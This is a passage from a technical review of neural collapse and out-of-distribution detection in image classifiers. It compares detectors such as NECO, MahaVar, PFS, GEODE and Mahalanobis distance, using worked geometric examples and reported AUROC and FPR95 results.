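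ReLU features can't be negative, so they can't cancel out in this way. If their average were exactly perpendicular to every class mean, every feature would be too. But the measured averages are only nearly perpendicular, and with many classes that is weak evidence that the individual features are. For example, 100 class means of length 1, each along its own axis, form a perfect simplex ETF once centred. If unfamiliar features landed exactly on these means, in equal numbers, each would have a NECO ratio of 1 and its position would look entirely familiar. Yet their average would have a cosine of only 0.1 with each class mean. With ten classes the cosine would be 0.32, so a low value would be more informative.

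Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge that a zero score for the average doesn't imply a zero score for each input. They also hypothesize that OOD features form their own cluster, perpendicular to the class means. To support this, they plot features along the first two principal components and show that the OOD features gather around the origin. The plot is suggestive, but with ten classes a feature vector can be near zero in two components and large in the others.

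They also computed NC1 on the OOD datasets, where it rose or settled at a high value, and took this as a sign that the unfamiliar classes merge into one group. The classes may well overlap, but NC1 can also be high because the points within each class are widely scattered, in which case the class mean describes individual points badly.

Measurements of individual features are more informative. Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, took an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and measured features from the global mean, with these averages:

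| Source of pictures | Length, relative to training pictures | Largest cosine with a class mean | Share of length inside the ID subspace | Length outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1.00 | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.96 |
| Near-OOD | 0.836 | 0.719 | 0.953 | 1.24 |
| Far-OOD | 0.761 | 0.699 | 0.949 | 1.37 |

The near-OOD share of 0.953 is close to the one in the invented example. Squaring it shows that about 91% of the squared length lies in the familiar subspace, compared with 96% for training pictures. Unfamiliar features in this network therefore stay mostly within that subspace, but they have somewhat more length outside it than training features do. A detector called CORE uses this leftover part.

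Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, found a difference in the same direction across many more networks. They measured the share of each feature vector's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the class means. The average share was higher for familiar than for unfamiliar inputs in all 22 combinations of network and dataset in which the features had at least as many dimensions as there were classes. Kang and colleagues' account of fading signals gives a reason to expect this, since unfamiliar features overlap less with the directions that the weights respond to. But less overlap is a much weaker claim than orthogonality, and the difference in averages may be too small to tell reliably whether a single picture is familiar.

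The largest cosine with a class mean differs far more between familiar and unfamiliar inputs than the share of the feature inside the subspace does. Unfamiliar features mostly stay in the familiar subspace but point between the class means. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) expects this of near-OOD inputs in particular, and argues that orthogonality is too strict a requirement for them. For example, a point halfway between two class means lies entirely inside the subspace, so its NECO ratio is 1. But in a simplex ETF centred on the origin, it is shorter than the means, by half with three classes and by a third with ten. BootOOD therefore trains networks to make such in-between features shorter.

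### Alignment with the predicted class

Liu and Qin measure whether a feature vector points towards the class that the network has chosen. Under complete collapse, each training feature h reaches its class mean μ_c, by NC1. The centred mean μ_c − μ_G also points the same way as the weight vector w_c, by NC3. Together these give

h − μ_G → λ w_c, where λ = ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ / ‖w_c‖

A training picture's centred features therefore end up parallel to the weight vector of its class. Liu and Qin turn this into a score for any new picture, with c now the predicted class:

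score = ‖w_c‖ × cos(w_c, h − μ_G) + α‖h‖₁

The first term measures alignment, so thresholding it accepts features inside a cone around each weight vector. Multiplying by ‖w_c‖ widens the cone for classes with larger weights, whose features seem to be less compact. The second term is the ℓ1 norm, and α controls its influence.

Alignment can catch inputs that NECO's ratio misses. Suppose the class means in the earlier example have length 3 and lie 120 degrees apart, with one at (3, 0, 0). The unfamiliar features (3, 0, 1) and (−3, 0, 1) both have a NECO ratio of 0.95. The cosine with the predicted class mean is 0.95 for (3, 0, 1) but only 0.47 for (−3, 0, 1), which points between two classes. Alignment therefore flags (−3, 0, 1), but neither score flags (3, 0, 1), because it happens to lie close to a class mean.

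The derivation covers only training features. Liu and Qin hypothesize that unfamiliar features will lack this alignment because training never shaped them. In their test on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, familiar features stayed closer to the weight vectors than house-number features did throughout training. By the fiftieth pass through the data, their detector had an AUROC of 0.944 on house numbers, compared with 0.913 for softmax confidence.

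They explain length similarly. They argue that a simplex ETF needs room, so familiar features must move away from the origin, while nothing pushes unfamiliar features outwards. But a simplex ETF is defined only by angles and relative lengths, so an arrangement a hundred times smaller would also satisfy the definition. Something else in training must account for the length, such as the pressure to make the correct logit large.

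The benefit of each term depends on the network. These are average AUROCs from Liu and Qin on the OpenOOD test sets:

| Training data and network | Alignment only | Alignment and norm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.844 | 0.886 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 0.933 | 0.936 |
| ImageNet, Swin v2 | 0.789 | 0.810 |

The norm added nothing on CIFAR-10, where nearest-neighbour distance did better than either version, with an AUROC of 0.922. The norm helped most in the ImageNet ResNet-50, where its AUROC alone was only 0.789. Adding it to nearest-neighbour distance in that network also raised the AUROC from 0.824 to 0.864. Length and direction evidently carry partly separate information, even where length alone is a weak detector.

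### The spread of distances to all the classes

A familiar picture should be close to one class mean and far from all the others. Kim and Yoon sorted each picture's Mahalanobis distances to the class means and found this pattern, with one small distance followed by a plateau of large ones. For unfamiliar pictures, the smallest distance stood out less. Their score, MahaVar, therefore rewards variation among the distances:

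score = −(smallest d_c) + α × variance of d_c over the classes

Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, computed after rescaling every feature vector to length 1, as in Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++*.

The variance of the squared Euclidean distances from a feature vector to the class means can be the same whether the vector is close to one class or far from one. If three class means of length 1 lie 120 degrees apart, a familiar feature vector exactly on one of them, at (1, 0, 0), has squared distances of 0, 3 and 3, with a variance of 2. The unfamiliar vector (3, 0, 1), rescaled to length 1, has squared distances of 0.10, 2.95 and 2.95, with a variance of 1.8. The vector (−3, 0, 1), rescaled in the same way, also has a variance of 1.8, but its squared distances are 3.90, 1.05 and 1.05, so it is unusually far from one class and not close to any.

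The variances match because both vectors have 90% of their squared length in the plane. Kim and Yoon prove that, when the class means form a simplex ETF around the origin,

variance = 4R²ρ / (C − 1)

where R is the length of the class means, C is the number of classes, and ρ is the share of the feature vector's squared length in the subspace the means span. If NECO used exactly that subspace, ρ would be the square of its ratio. In this idealised setting, the variance and NECO therefore carry the same information, and neither depends on where in the subspace a feature vector points.

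Kim and Yoon also prove that every familiar input has a higher variance than any unfamiliar input that points far enough away from all the class means. In a perfectly collapsed network, the unfamiliar input's cosine with every class mean must be between −1/√(C − 1) and 1/√(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. The upper limit is 0.33 for ten classes and 0.03 for a thousand. In the CIFAR-10 network that Abrahao measured, the largest cosine averaged about 0.7 for both near-OOD and far-OOD pictures. The theorem doesn't cover inputs like these, though their variance may still be lower in practice.

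Another result drops this condition but assumes that familiar features lie entirely inside the subspace, an assumption that Kim and Yoon describe as an idealised limit. They note that one can check how far a network has collapsed, but that this gives no information about "which OOD samples will be encountered at test time".

The variance helps modestly in practice. Averaged over three ImageNet networks, it raised the AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886 and lowered the FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. Used alone, it had an AUROC of only 0.599 and did slightly worse than guessing on textures. The AUROC gain was about 0.012 for ResNet-50 and Swin-B, but only 0.003 for ViT-B, which is a transformer like Swin-B. Kim and Yoon attribute the smaller gain to ViT-B having fewer features than classes.

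Averages also hide some large reversals. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adding the variance cut the FPR95 on handwritten digits from 28.7% to 8.9% but raised it on house numbers from 60.2% to 83.9%. Performance also depends on the weight α. In the ResNet-50, setting α to 0.05 raised the AUROC on validation data from 0.923 to 0.928, but setting it to 0.2 lowered the AUROC to 0.893. Kim and Yoon chose α using real unfamiliar images from OpenOOD's validation sets, so MahaVar doesn't strictly meet the requirement that a detector work without examples of what it must detect.

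### The null space

Any part of a feature vector that is perpendicular to all the final layer's weight vectors lies in that layer's null space and has no effect on the logits. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the ten weight vectors span at most ten of the 512 feature dimensions, so the null space has at least 502 dimensions. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. A ViT-B also trained on ImageNet has more classes than features and may have no null space.

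Suppose the weight vectors lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, the global mean is at the origin, and one class's weight vector points along the first axis. A familiar picture has features (3, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar one has (3, 0, 10). The two get identical logits, so softmax confidence and the largest logit can't tell them apart. Every score that uses the whole feature vector changes:

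| Score | Familiar: (3, 0, 0) | Unfamiliar: (3, 0, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Same | Same |
| Feature norm | 3 | 10.4 |
| NECO ratio | 1 | 0.29 |
| Cosine with the predicted class's weight vector | 1 | 0.29 |
| Distance from (3, 0, 0) | 0 | 10 |

The component in the null space increases the feature vector's norm, which lowers the ratio and the cosine. The increase works against detectors that rely on unfamiliar features having small norms. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances also depend on the null-space component.

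The null space has plenty of room to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) train networks to use this space. They describe ordinary OOD features as scattered through the feature space. They also found that when a CIFAR-10 network was trained to give uncertain predictions on a set of auxiliary OOD images, the features of house numbers still lay almost entirely in the familiar subspace. The need to train for orthogonality suggests that it does not reliably arise by itself.

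The PFS method adds a penalty equal to the average absolute cosine between the features of auxiliary OOD images and the weight vectors. Reducing this penalty to zero moves those features into the null space. Another term pulls familiar features towards the weight vector of their class. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, PFS had an average AUROC of 0.940 and an FPR95 of 29.6%. That FPR95 was about eight percentage points lower than the result of training on the auxiliary images without the added terms.

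Abrahao reimplemented PFS and tested several OOD scores on the resulting CIFAR-10 network. The push into the null space had worked, since only 7.3% of the energy (squared length) of OOD features remained in the subspace that the final layer uses. Softmax confidence detected near-OOD inputs well, with an AUROC of 0.938, but nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.144, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, softmax confidence reached 0.879 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.198. After ordinary training on auxiliary images, nearest-neighbour distance still reached 0.889 on CIFAR-10, so such training didn't cause the failure.

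Abrahao's explanation starts from the Pythagorean theorem. If a familiar feature vector of length r lies in the subspace that the final layer uses, and an unfamiliar one of length s lies in the null space, the distance between them is √(r² + s²). That distance is the same for every class, so it gives no information about how the unfamiliar input relates to particular classes.

This can't be the whole explanation, because equal distances can still be large. If familiar features cluster tightly around (3, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar picture has features (0, 0, 3), they are about 4.2 apart, and a nearest-neighbour detector would easily reject the unfamiliar picture. But an AUROC of 0.144 means the unfamiliar picture was closer to its neighbours in the training data than the familiar one was in about 86% of pairs. Abrahao acknowledges that the outcome also depends on how tightly the training features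 cluster.

The result comes from Abrahao's own version of PFS, in a paper that proposes a competing method, but it shows a practical risk. The distances still separated most pairs, and reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.856, though nobody would know to reverse it without examples of unfamiliar inputs.

Abrahao's alternative, GEODE, leaves more of the geometry intact. It creates artificial OOD features by shuffling the entries of familiar ones within a batch, and trains the network to shorten them. The target length is

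t = 0.2 × s² × r

where s is the artificial feature vector's largest cosine with a class mean, and r is the average length of familiar features. Vectors that point towards a class keep some of their length, while those unrelated to any class shrink towards zero. On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, seven standard scores had AUROCs between 0.890 and 0.923 on the resulting network. Nearest-neighbour distance had the lowest, slightly below the 0.906 it reached on an ordinary network.

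## Do more strongly collapsed networks recognise unfamiliar inputs better?

We might expect stronger neural collapse to help detectors because it draws each class's features closer to their mean. Suppose an unfamiliar picture's features lie at a distance of 2 from the nearest class mean in a two-dimensional space. If that class's members scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, about 14% of them are at least as far away, so a detector that uses distance will often confuse them with the unfamiliar picture. If the standard deviation is 0.2, practically none are that far away.

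This argument assumes that training draws the features of familiar inputs together without moving those of unfamiliar inputs, but it could pull both towards the class means. Whether stronger collapse helps therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the results depend heavily on the detector.

### Normalising features during training

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, changed standard ResNets only by rescaling every feature vector to length 1 before the final layer. Their detector modelled the features of familiar inputs as a mixture of Gaussian distributions and rejected inputs whose features fell where the density was low. The modified networks collapsed earlier in training and, after a small fraction of the training time, detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as the originals.

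Ben Ammar and colleagues cite this work as a demonstration that collapsed networks detect unfamiliar inputs better. Haas and colleagues more cautiously wrote that they did not consider collapse the only mechanism. Normalisation changed both the features that the detector used and the speed of collapse, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. In a follow-up, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024) describe the connection to collapse as "not clear".

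The follow-up also gives a reason to expect collapse to harm detectors that rely on the feature norm. Haas and colleagues hypothesise that networks reach the equally long class means of neural collapse by producing features of similar length for almost any input, which would make the norm less useful for recognising unfamiliar ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without feature normalisation, the average norm was nearly the same for CIFAR-10 pictures, house numbers, scrambled pictures and random noise. When they normalised features during training and measured the norm just before the rescaling step, CIFAR-10 pictures had much longer features than the other inputs.

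Normalisation rescales each feature vector, so the loss depends only on the vector's direction and the gradient is perpendicular to the vector. Each update therefore makes the vector longer. For example, if a vector of length 3 moves by 1 in a perpendicular direction, its new length is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. Haas and colleagues suggest that pictures with common visual features receive more of these updates and so end up with larger norms. Consistent with this, the training pictures with the longest final features were those whose features had moved the most during training, but the exact cause remains open.

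The table gives the AUROC of the feature norm for networks trained on CIFAR-10. CCT is a compact vision transformer, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network.

| Network | House numbers, ordinary training | House numbers, normalised | CIFAR-100, ordinary training | CIFAR-100, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.824 | 0.958 | 0.844 | 0.884 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.778 | 0.974 | 0.810 | 0.887 |
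| ResNet-50 | 0.858 | 0.986 | 0.777 | 0.904 |
| CCT | 0.622 | 0.920 | 0.709 | 0.897 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.821 | 0.884 | 0.822 | 0.855 |

Normalisation doesn't always help. In a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, normalisation lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.635 to 0.620 and accuracy from 46.5% to 39.9%.

The two papers are compatible because collapse can help a detector that models the density of feature directions but make the feature norm less informative. Normalising features during training lets their directions collapse without forcing their original lengths to become equal. More training, which usually strengthens collapse, did not reliably improve the normalised networks. When Haas and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 for 350 passes through the data instead of 100, the AUROC of its feature norm fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on house numbers and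 from 0.904 to 0.889 on CIFAR-100.

### A trade-off between detection and transfer

Harun and colleagues studied how collapse relates to both detection and transfer (how useful the features are for learning new classes). They trained networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training pictures. They then used eight other datasets, including flowers, birds, aircraft, pets and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. They used each dataset both as unfamiliar inputs to reject and as new classes for a linear probe to learn.

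Their detector was the energy score, which combines all the logits:

energy score = log(e^logit₁ + e^logit₂ + … + e^logit_C)

A higher score indicates a more familiar input. When one class dominates, the score is close to the largest logit. For example, logits of 6, 0 and 0 give a score of 6.005, and logits of 3, 0 and 0 give 3.095.

Harun and colleagues first compared the layers of a single VGG17 network on four of the datasets. NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error and −0.60 with probe error. Since a lower NC1 means stronger collapse, the more collapsed layers were better at detection and worse at transfer. Before computing the correlations, they rescaled the errors on each dataset so that the best layer had 0 and the worst had 1. This lets them combine datasets of different difficulty, but also gives a two-point difference between layers on one dataset the same weight as a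 fifty-point difference on another.

They concluded that one set of features can't serve both transfer and detection well, and built networks with two sets. The main network (the encoder) supplies the features for transfer, and two further layers (the projector) supply those for detection.

To limit collapse in the encoder, they added a penalty for crowded features:

penalty = −average of log(distance to the nearest other feature vector in the batch)

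A nearest distance of 0.1 contributes 2.3 to this average, and a distance of 0.01 contributes 4.6. The penalty grows without limit as features merge, so the encoder can't collapse completely. To encourage collapse in the projector, they fixed its weights in a simplex ETF arrangement and rescaled its output to length 1, as Haas and colleagues had done.

| Network | Features | NC1 | FPR95 | Probe error |
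|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.341 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.769 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.748 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In all three networks, the projector was more collapsed, detected unfamiliar inputs better and transferred worse. The same was true of a ResNet-34 and a larger ViT. Detection was still poor, since even the best projector accepted 65% of unfamiliar inputs and 99% of the aircraft. Some of the accepted inputs may actually have been familiar, because the pets dataset includes Chihuahuas and boxers, which are also ImageNet-100 classes.

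### Is collapse the cause?

The layers of a network differ in many ways besides collapse. Later layers have had more opportunity to discard irrelevant detail and are closer to the training loss. Anything that changes steadily with depth will correlate with NC1, even if it is unrelated to collapse. The projector's features also classified familiar pictures better than the encoder's (12.6% error versus 15.5% in VGG17), which could itself improve detection.

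Comparing whole networks avoids part of this problem. Harun and colleagues compared their design with standard versions of the same networks. In VGG17, NC1 fell from 0.766 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 94.9% to 65.1%. ResNet-18 showed a similar pattern. In ViT-Tiny, however, FPR95 fell from 90.2% to 83.2% while NC1 rose from 2.467 to 2.748. Detection improved even though collapse weakened, so something else in the new design must have helped. More than half of the average improvement came from CIFAR-100.

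Harun and colleagues also changed one component of the VGG17 design at a time, which comes closer to a controlled test. The table combines these results, with NC1 measured in the projector.

| Change to the design | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer fixed as a simplex ETF | 0.088 | 69.5% |
| No penalty for crowded features | 0.260 | 67.5% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| Batch normalisation | 0.372 | 69.5% |
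| Projector with one layer | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| **No change** | **0.393** | **65.1%** |
| Double the penalty for crowded features | 0.428 | 65.9% |
| Squared-error loss | 0.469 | 71.8% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
| No rescaling in the projector | 0.579 | 68.9% |

The trainable projector and the projector without rescaling both had weaker collapse and worse detection, which supports the idea that collapse helps. But all five changes that strengthened collapse also made detection worse, and the rank correlation between NC1 and FPR95 across the ten versions is 0.07. Ten versions is a small sample, and if the unchanged design was chosen for its good results, most changes to it would look harmful whatever they did to collapse. Still, a strong causal effect of NC1 should be visible here.

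The network with the fixed final layer is the clearest counterexample. Its NC1 was less than a quarter of the original, yet its FPR95 was 4.4 percentage points higher. The effect also varied greatly between datasets. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 improved from 48.2% to 26.5%, but on flowers it worsened from 42.4% to 73.0%.

The evidence that collapse harms transfer is somewhat stronger. Collapse removes differences between pictures of the same class, and a probe may need those differences to learn new classes. Harun and colleagues raised the weight of the crowding penalty in four steps in a VGG17 trained on ten ImageNet classes. Average probe error fell at each step, from 77.8% to 65.0%, while error on familiar pictures rose from 9.2% to 12.8%.

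NC1 alone doesn't determine transfer, though. Fixing the final layer of the ImageNet-100 network weakened collapse in the encoder, raising its NC1 from 2.175 to 3.794, but the probe error also rose, from 41.9% to 57.4%. Training with squared-error loss barely changed the encoder's NC1, yet the probe error was 59.6%.

Comparing ordinary networks wouldn't isolate the effect of collapse either, because the settings that influence it may affect detection in other ways. Pan and Cao (2026), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, found stronger collapse in networks with batch normalisation, suitable weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and lower training loss. Some forms of collapse may also harm detection. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* identifies a collapse of features in networks that normalise their logits during training, and reports that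 adding a training term based on distances between features improved a wide range of detectors.

### Which detectors suit which networks?

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked whether the best detector depends on how collapsed a network is. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch with three methods, and on ViTs fine-tuned from pre-trained weights. The training datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 grouped into 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text.

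Small differences between detectors often reflect chance, so the researchers looked for groups of top-ranked detectors. They ranked the detectors in every experiment and used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. If so, they compared each pair with a Conover test. A "top clique" is a group that includes the best-ranked detector and in which no two members differ significantly. For example, suppose A ranks best and is significantly better than C, but B does not differ significantly from either. The top clique then contains A and B but not C.

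These scores appeared most consistently in the top cliques:

| Unfamiliar inputs | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

CTM compares a feature vector with the class means, fDBD uses its distances to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide uses nearby training features. Reconstruction error, residual and ViM use the part of a feature vector that the main patterns in the training features don't capture. pNML uses the classifier's output probabilities.

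The VGG-13 networks were much more collapsed than the ViTs. One measure of collapse is the mismatch between the class means and the final layer's weights, which is zero under complete collapse. Its average for each training dataset was 0.03 to 0.13 in VGG-13 and 0.85 to 1.27 in the ViTs. It makes sense that comparisons with class means work better when features cluster tightly around them. But the two groups also differ in architecture and pre-training, so this contrast doesn't show that collapse is responsible.

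Comparisons within each group are more informative. For every pair of network configurations, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier calculated how much the two differed on eight measures of collapse and in how the 22 scores ranked. They then correlated the two sets of differences and compared the result with 9,999 random shuffles, a procedure called a Mantel test. The correlations were 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three VGG-13 training methods and 0.70 for the ViTs. Networks with similar collapse therefore tend to have similar score rankings. The association remained in all four groups after controlling for performance on familiar data, and in three of the four after also controlling for the training dataset.

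They also tested whether the collapse measures could help choose detectors for a new network. Using the VGG-13 results, they trained a simple model to predict which scores would be competitive, then used it to shortlist scores for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. They measured each shortlist's regret, the gap in AUGRC between its best score and the best of all 22. AUGRC measures undetected errors, and lower is better.

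| Unfamiliar inputs | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist | Best single fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 |

Predicted shortlists reduced regret by 55% to 80% compared with the best fixed score, but random shortlists of the same size achieved more than half of that reduction. Each shortlist contained about eight scores, and regret counts only the best of these, which a user couldn't identify in advance. The collapse measures added useful information only for closely related networks. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, the predicted shortlists did about as well as random ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that a causal test would require training networks with controlled degrees of collapse.

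### Does collapse hide simple inputs?

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, argue that collapse makes detectors miss inputs that look plainly different from the training data, such as handwritten digits or sensor noise. As a network collapses, its features come to vary mostly along a few main directions. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, those directions contained 490 times as much variance as all the others together. Peng and colleagues propose that differences along the main directions dominate any distance between features and mask smaller anomalies in the others.

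This kind of masking is possible. Suppose the features of familiar pictures are typically 0.5 from their nearest neighbour, with almost all of that distance along the main directions. An unfamiliar picture is also 0.5 away along those directions, but differs by a further 0.2 in a direction where familiar features hardly vary. Its nearest-neighbour distance is about √(0.5² + 0.2²), or 0.54, so it looks almost normal.

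But stronger collapse should make this anomaly easier to detect. If the usual distance between neighbours shrinks to 0.05 while the anomaly stays the same size, the unfamiliar picture's distance is about 0.21, roughly four times the usual value. Peng and colleagues compare the anomaly with the length of the whole feature vector, but a nearest-neighbour detector compares it with the distances between familiar features, which collapse reduces. Collapse would hide the anomaly only if it also shrank the anomaly or left familiar features widely spread along the main directions.

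Their detector, D-KNN, splits each feature vector into a main part, which lies along the main directions, and a leftover part. It measures the nearest-neighbour distance for each part and standardises it using the mean and spread of that distance on familiar pictures. It then averages the two results, so a small but unusual difference in the leftover part can count as much as a large one in the main part.

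Peng and colleagues tested three networks trained on CIFAR-100. The table shows the FPR95 on handwritten digits:

| Score | WideResNet | DenseNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.01% | 62.9% | 19.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 31.3% | 1.6% | 83.5% |
| D-KNN | 2.3% | 5.5% | 54.9% |

In the WideResNet, D-KNN greatly improves on nearest-neighbour distance, but the energy score is nearly perfect. The energy score uses the same penultimate features, so they contain the information needed to recognise the digits, and some detectors fail because of how they measure distance. In the DenseNet, nearest-neighbour distance already works well and D-KNN is slightly worse.

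Peng and colleagues did not vary the degree of collapse while keeping everything else fixed, and their comparisons don't fit the proposed cause well. They describe ResNet-18 as further from full collapse than the larger networks, yet its nearest-neighbour detector missed the most digits. They also report that supervised contrastive training, which draws images of the same class together, often produces more severe collapse than ordinary training. In the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, contrastive training reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 on digits from 24.2% to 6.5%.

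The evidence on sensor noise is also weaker than it looks. Peng and colleagues report that D-KNN reached an AUROC of 0.949 on pictures with Gaussian noise, up from 0.797 for softmax confidence, but nearest-neighbour distance already reached 0.934. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, D-KNN lowered the average FPR95 from 57.1% to 54.6% but raised it on textures from 11.9% to 15.9%, even though textures are among the simple inputs it was meant to detect.

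## Does distance to the class means work across architectures and training recipes?

Mahalanobis distance has produced some of the best and worst results so far. It accepted nearly every handwritten digit as in-distribution in the networks that Peng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, but it detected textures well in Park and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet. Its performance varies just as much between networks with the same architecture and about the same accuracy. Much of this variation comes from the lengths of the feature vectors, and a detector that ignores length is considerably more dependable.

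### How the score works

The Mahalanobis score needs the mean μ_c of each class's training features and the within-class covariance Σ_W, the same matrix that appears in NC1. The squared distance of a new feature vector h from class c is

d_c = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The detector takes the smallest of these distances over all the classes and rejects the picture if that distance is too large.

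When the features are uncorrelated, the formula squares each feature's difference from the class mean and divides it by that feature's variance. If training features have a standard deviation of 4 along one axis and 0.5 along another, a difference of 2 from the class mean adds (2/4)² = 0.25 along the first axis and (2/0.5)² = 16 along the second. A small difference in a direction where training features hardly vary can therefore add more than a large difference in a direction where they vary widely.

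This scaling is appropriate if each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which introduced the detector, took both assumptions from linear discriminant analysis, an older method of classification. Expanding the squared distance shows how they relate to an ordinary classifier:

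d_c = hᵀΣ_W⁻¹h − 2μ_cᵀΣ_W⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ_W⁻¹μ_c

The term hᵀΣ_W⁻¹h is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is closest. The remaining terms form a linear logit with weights Σ_W⁻¹μ_c and a fixed bias. If the assumptions hold, the class probabilities therefore have exactly the form of a softmax. But a softmax layer doesn't imply that the assumptions hold, because the network's features can have any shape.

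The 2018 paper checked the assumptions by assigning each picture to the class with the smallest distance. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites the result, which was at least as accurate as the softmax, as support for the assumptions. But the check doesn't test the term hᵀΣ_W⁻¹h, which is the same for every class and so doesn't affect which distance is smallest. A detector does depend on this term, because it helps determine how far h is from all the class means. A network could therefore pass the check and still have features that suit the detector badly.

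The original method also combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each test image to bring it closer to its nearest class. Most later work uses the penultimate-layer features alone.

### Relative distance, nearest neighbours and ViM

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) reports that the plain distance often fails on near-OOD inputs. It proposes the relative Mahalanobis distance, which fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance from its centre:

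relative distance = d_c − (h − μ_G)ᵀ Σ_T⁻¹ (h − μ_G)

Here μ_G is the global mean and Σ_T is the total covariance. The subtraction removes whatever makes a picture unusual for the dataset as a whole and leaves what makes it unusual for its class.

The two distances that make up the relative distance cancel completely in some directions. If we rescale the features so that the within-class spread is equal in every direction, the spread around the global mean equals the spread around a class mean wherever the class means coincide, so both distances contain the same term. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, at least 1,049 of the 2,048 directions contribute nothing to the relative distance.

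A nearest-neighbour detector measures distances to individual training examples rather than to class means, usually after rescaling every feature vector to length 1. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so only direction matters. This detector assumes nothing about the shape of a class, but it has to store the training features.

ViM uses the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features. The relative distance cancels much of this part. As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe it, ViM appends the length of this part to the logits as the logit of an extra class. A picture counts as unfamiliar when this extra logit is large compared with the others.

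### The same detector in 44 networks

Müller and Hein tested the plain distance on 44 publicly available ImageNet networks. They averaged each network's FPR95 over five OOD datasets from OpenOOD, including NINCO, whose makers removed photographs containing familiar objects by hand. The averages ranged from 19.7% to 95.5%.

Accuracy predicted these results poorly. SwinV2-B, a transformer that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly, accepted 58.2% of the NINCO pictures, while a ViT-B with 84.5% accuracy accepted only 31.3%.

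The ViT-B was trained with augreg, a carefully tuned combination of regularisation and random changes to the training pictures. Another ViT-B was fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights with a different learning rate and different changes to the pictures. It was slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its average FPR95 over the five datasets was 54.2%, compared with 25.7% for the augreg network. Since the architecture and pre-training were the same, the fine-tuning must account for the difference.

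Müller and Hein then checked the two assumptions. In a space with many dimensions, Gaussian vectors from one class should have similar lengths. For example, if 1,024 independent features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, nearly all the vectors have lengths between 30 and 34. When Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B, the lengths within each class varied little. The lengths of the real training features varied far more, both within and between classes, and some were so extreme that a Gaussian would almost never produce them.

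The assumption that all classes share one covariance also failed. In a typical direction, a class's variance differed from the shared variance by about 51% in SwinV2-B, 49% in DeiT3, another transformer, and 22% in the augreg ViT-B. The augreg ViT-B also had feature lengths close to those a Gaussian would produce.

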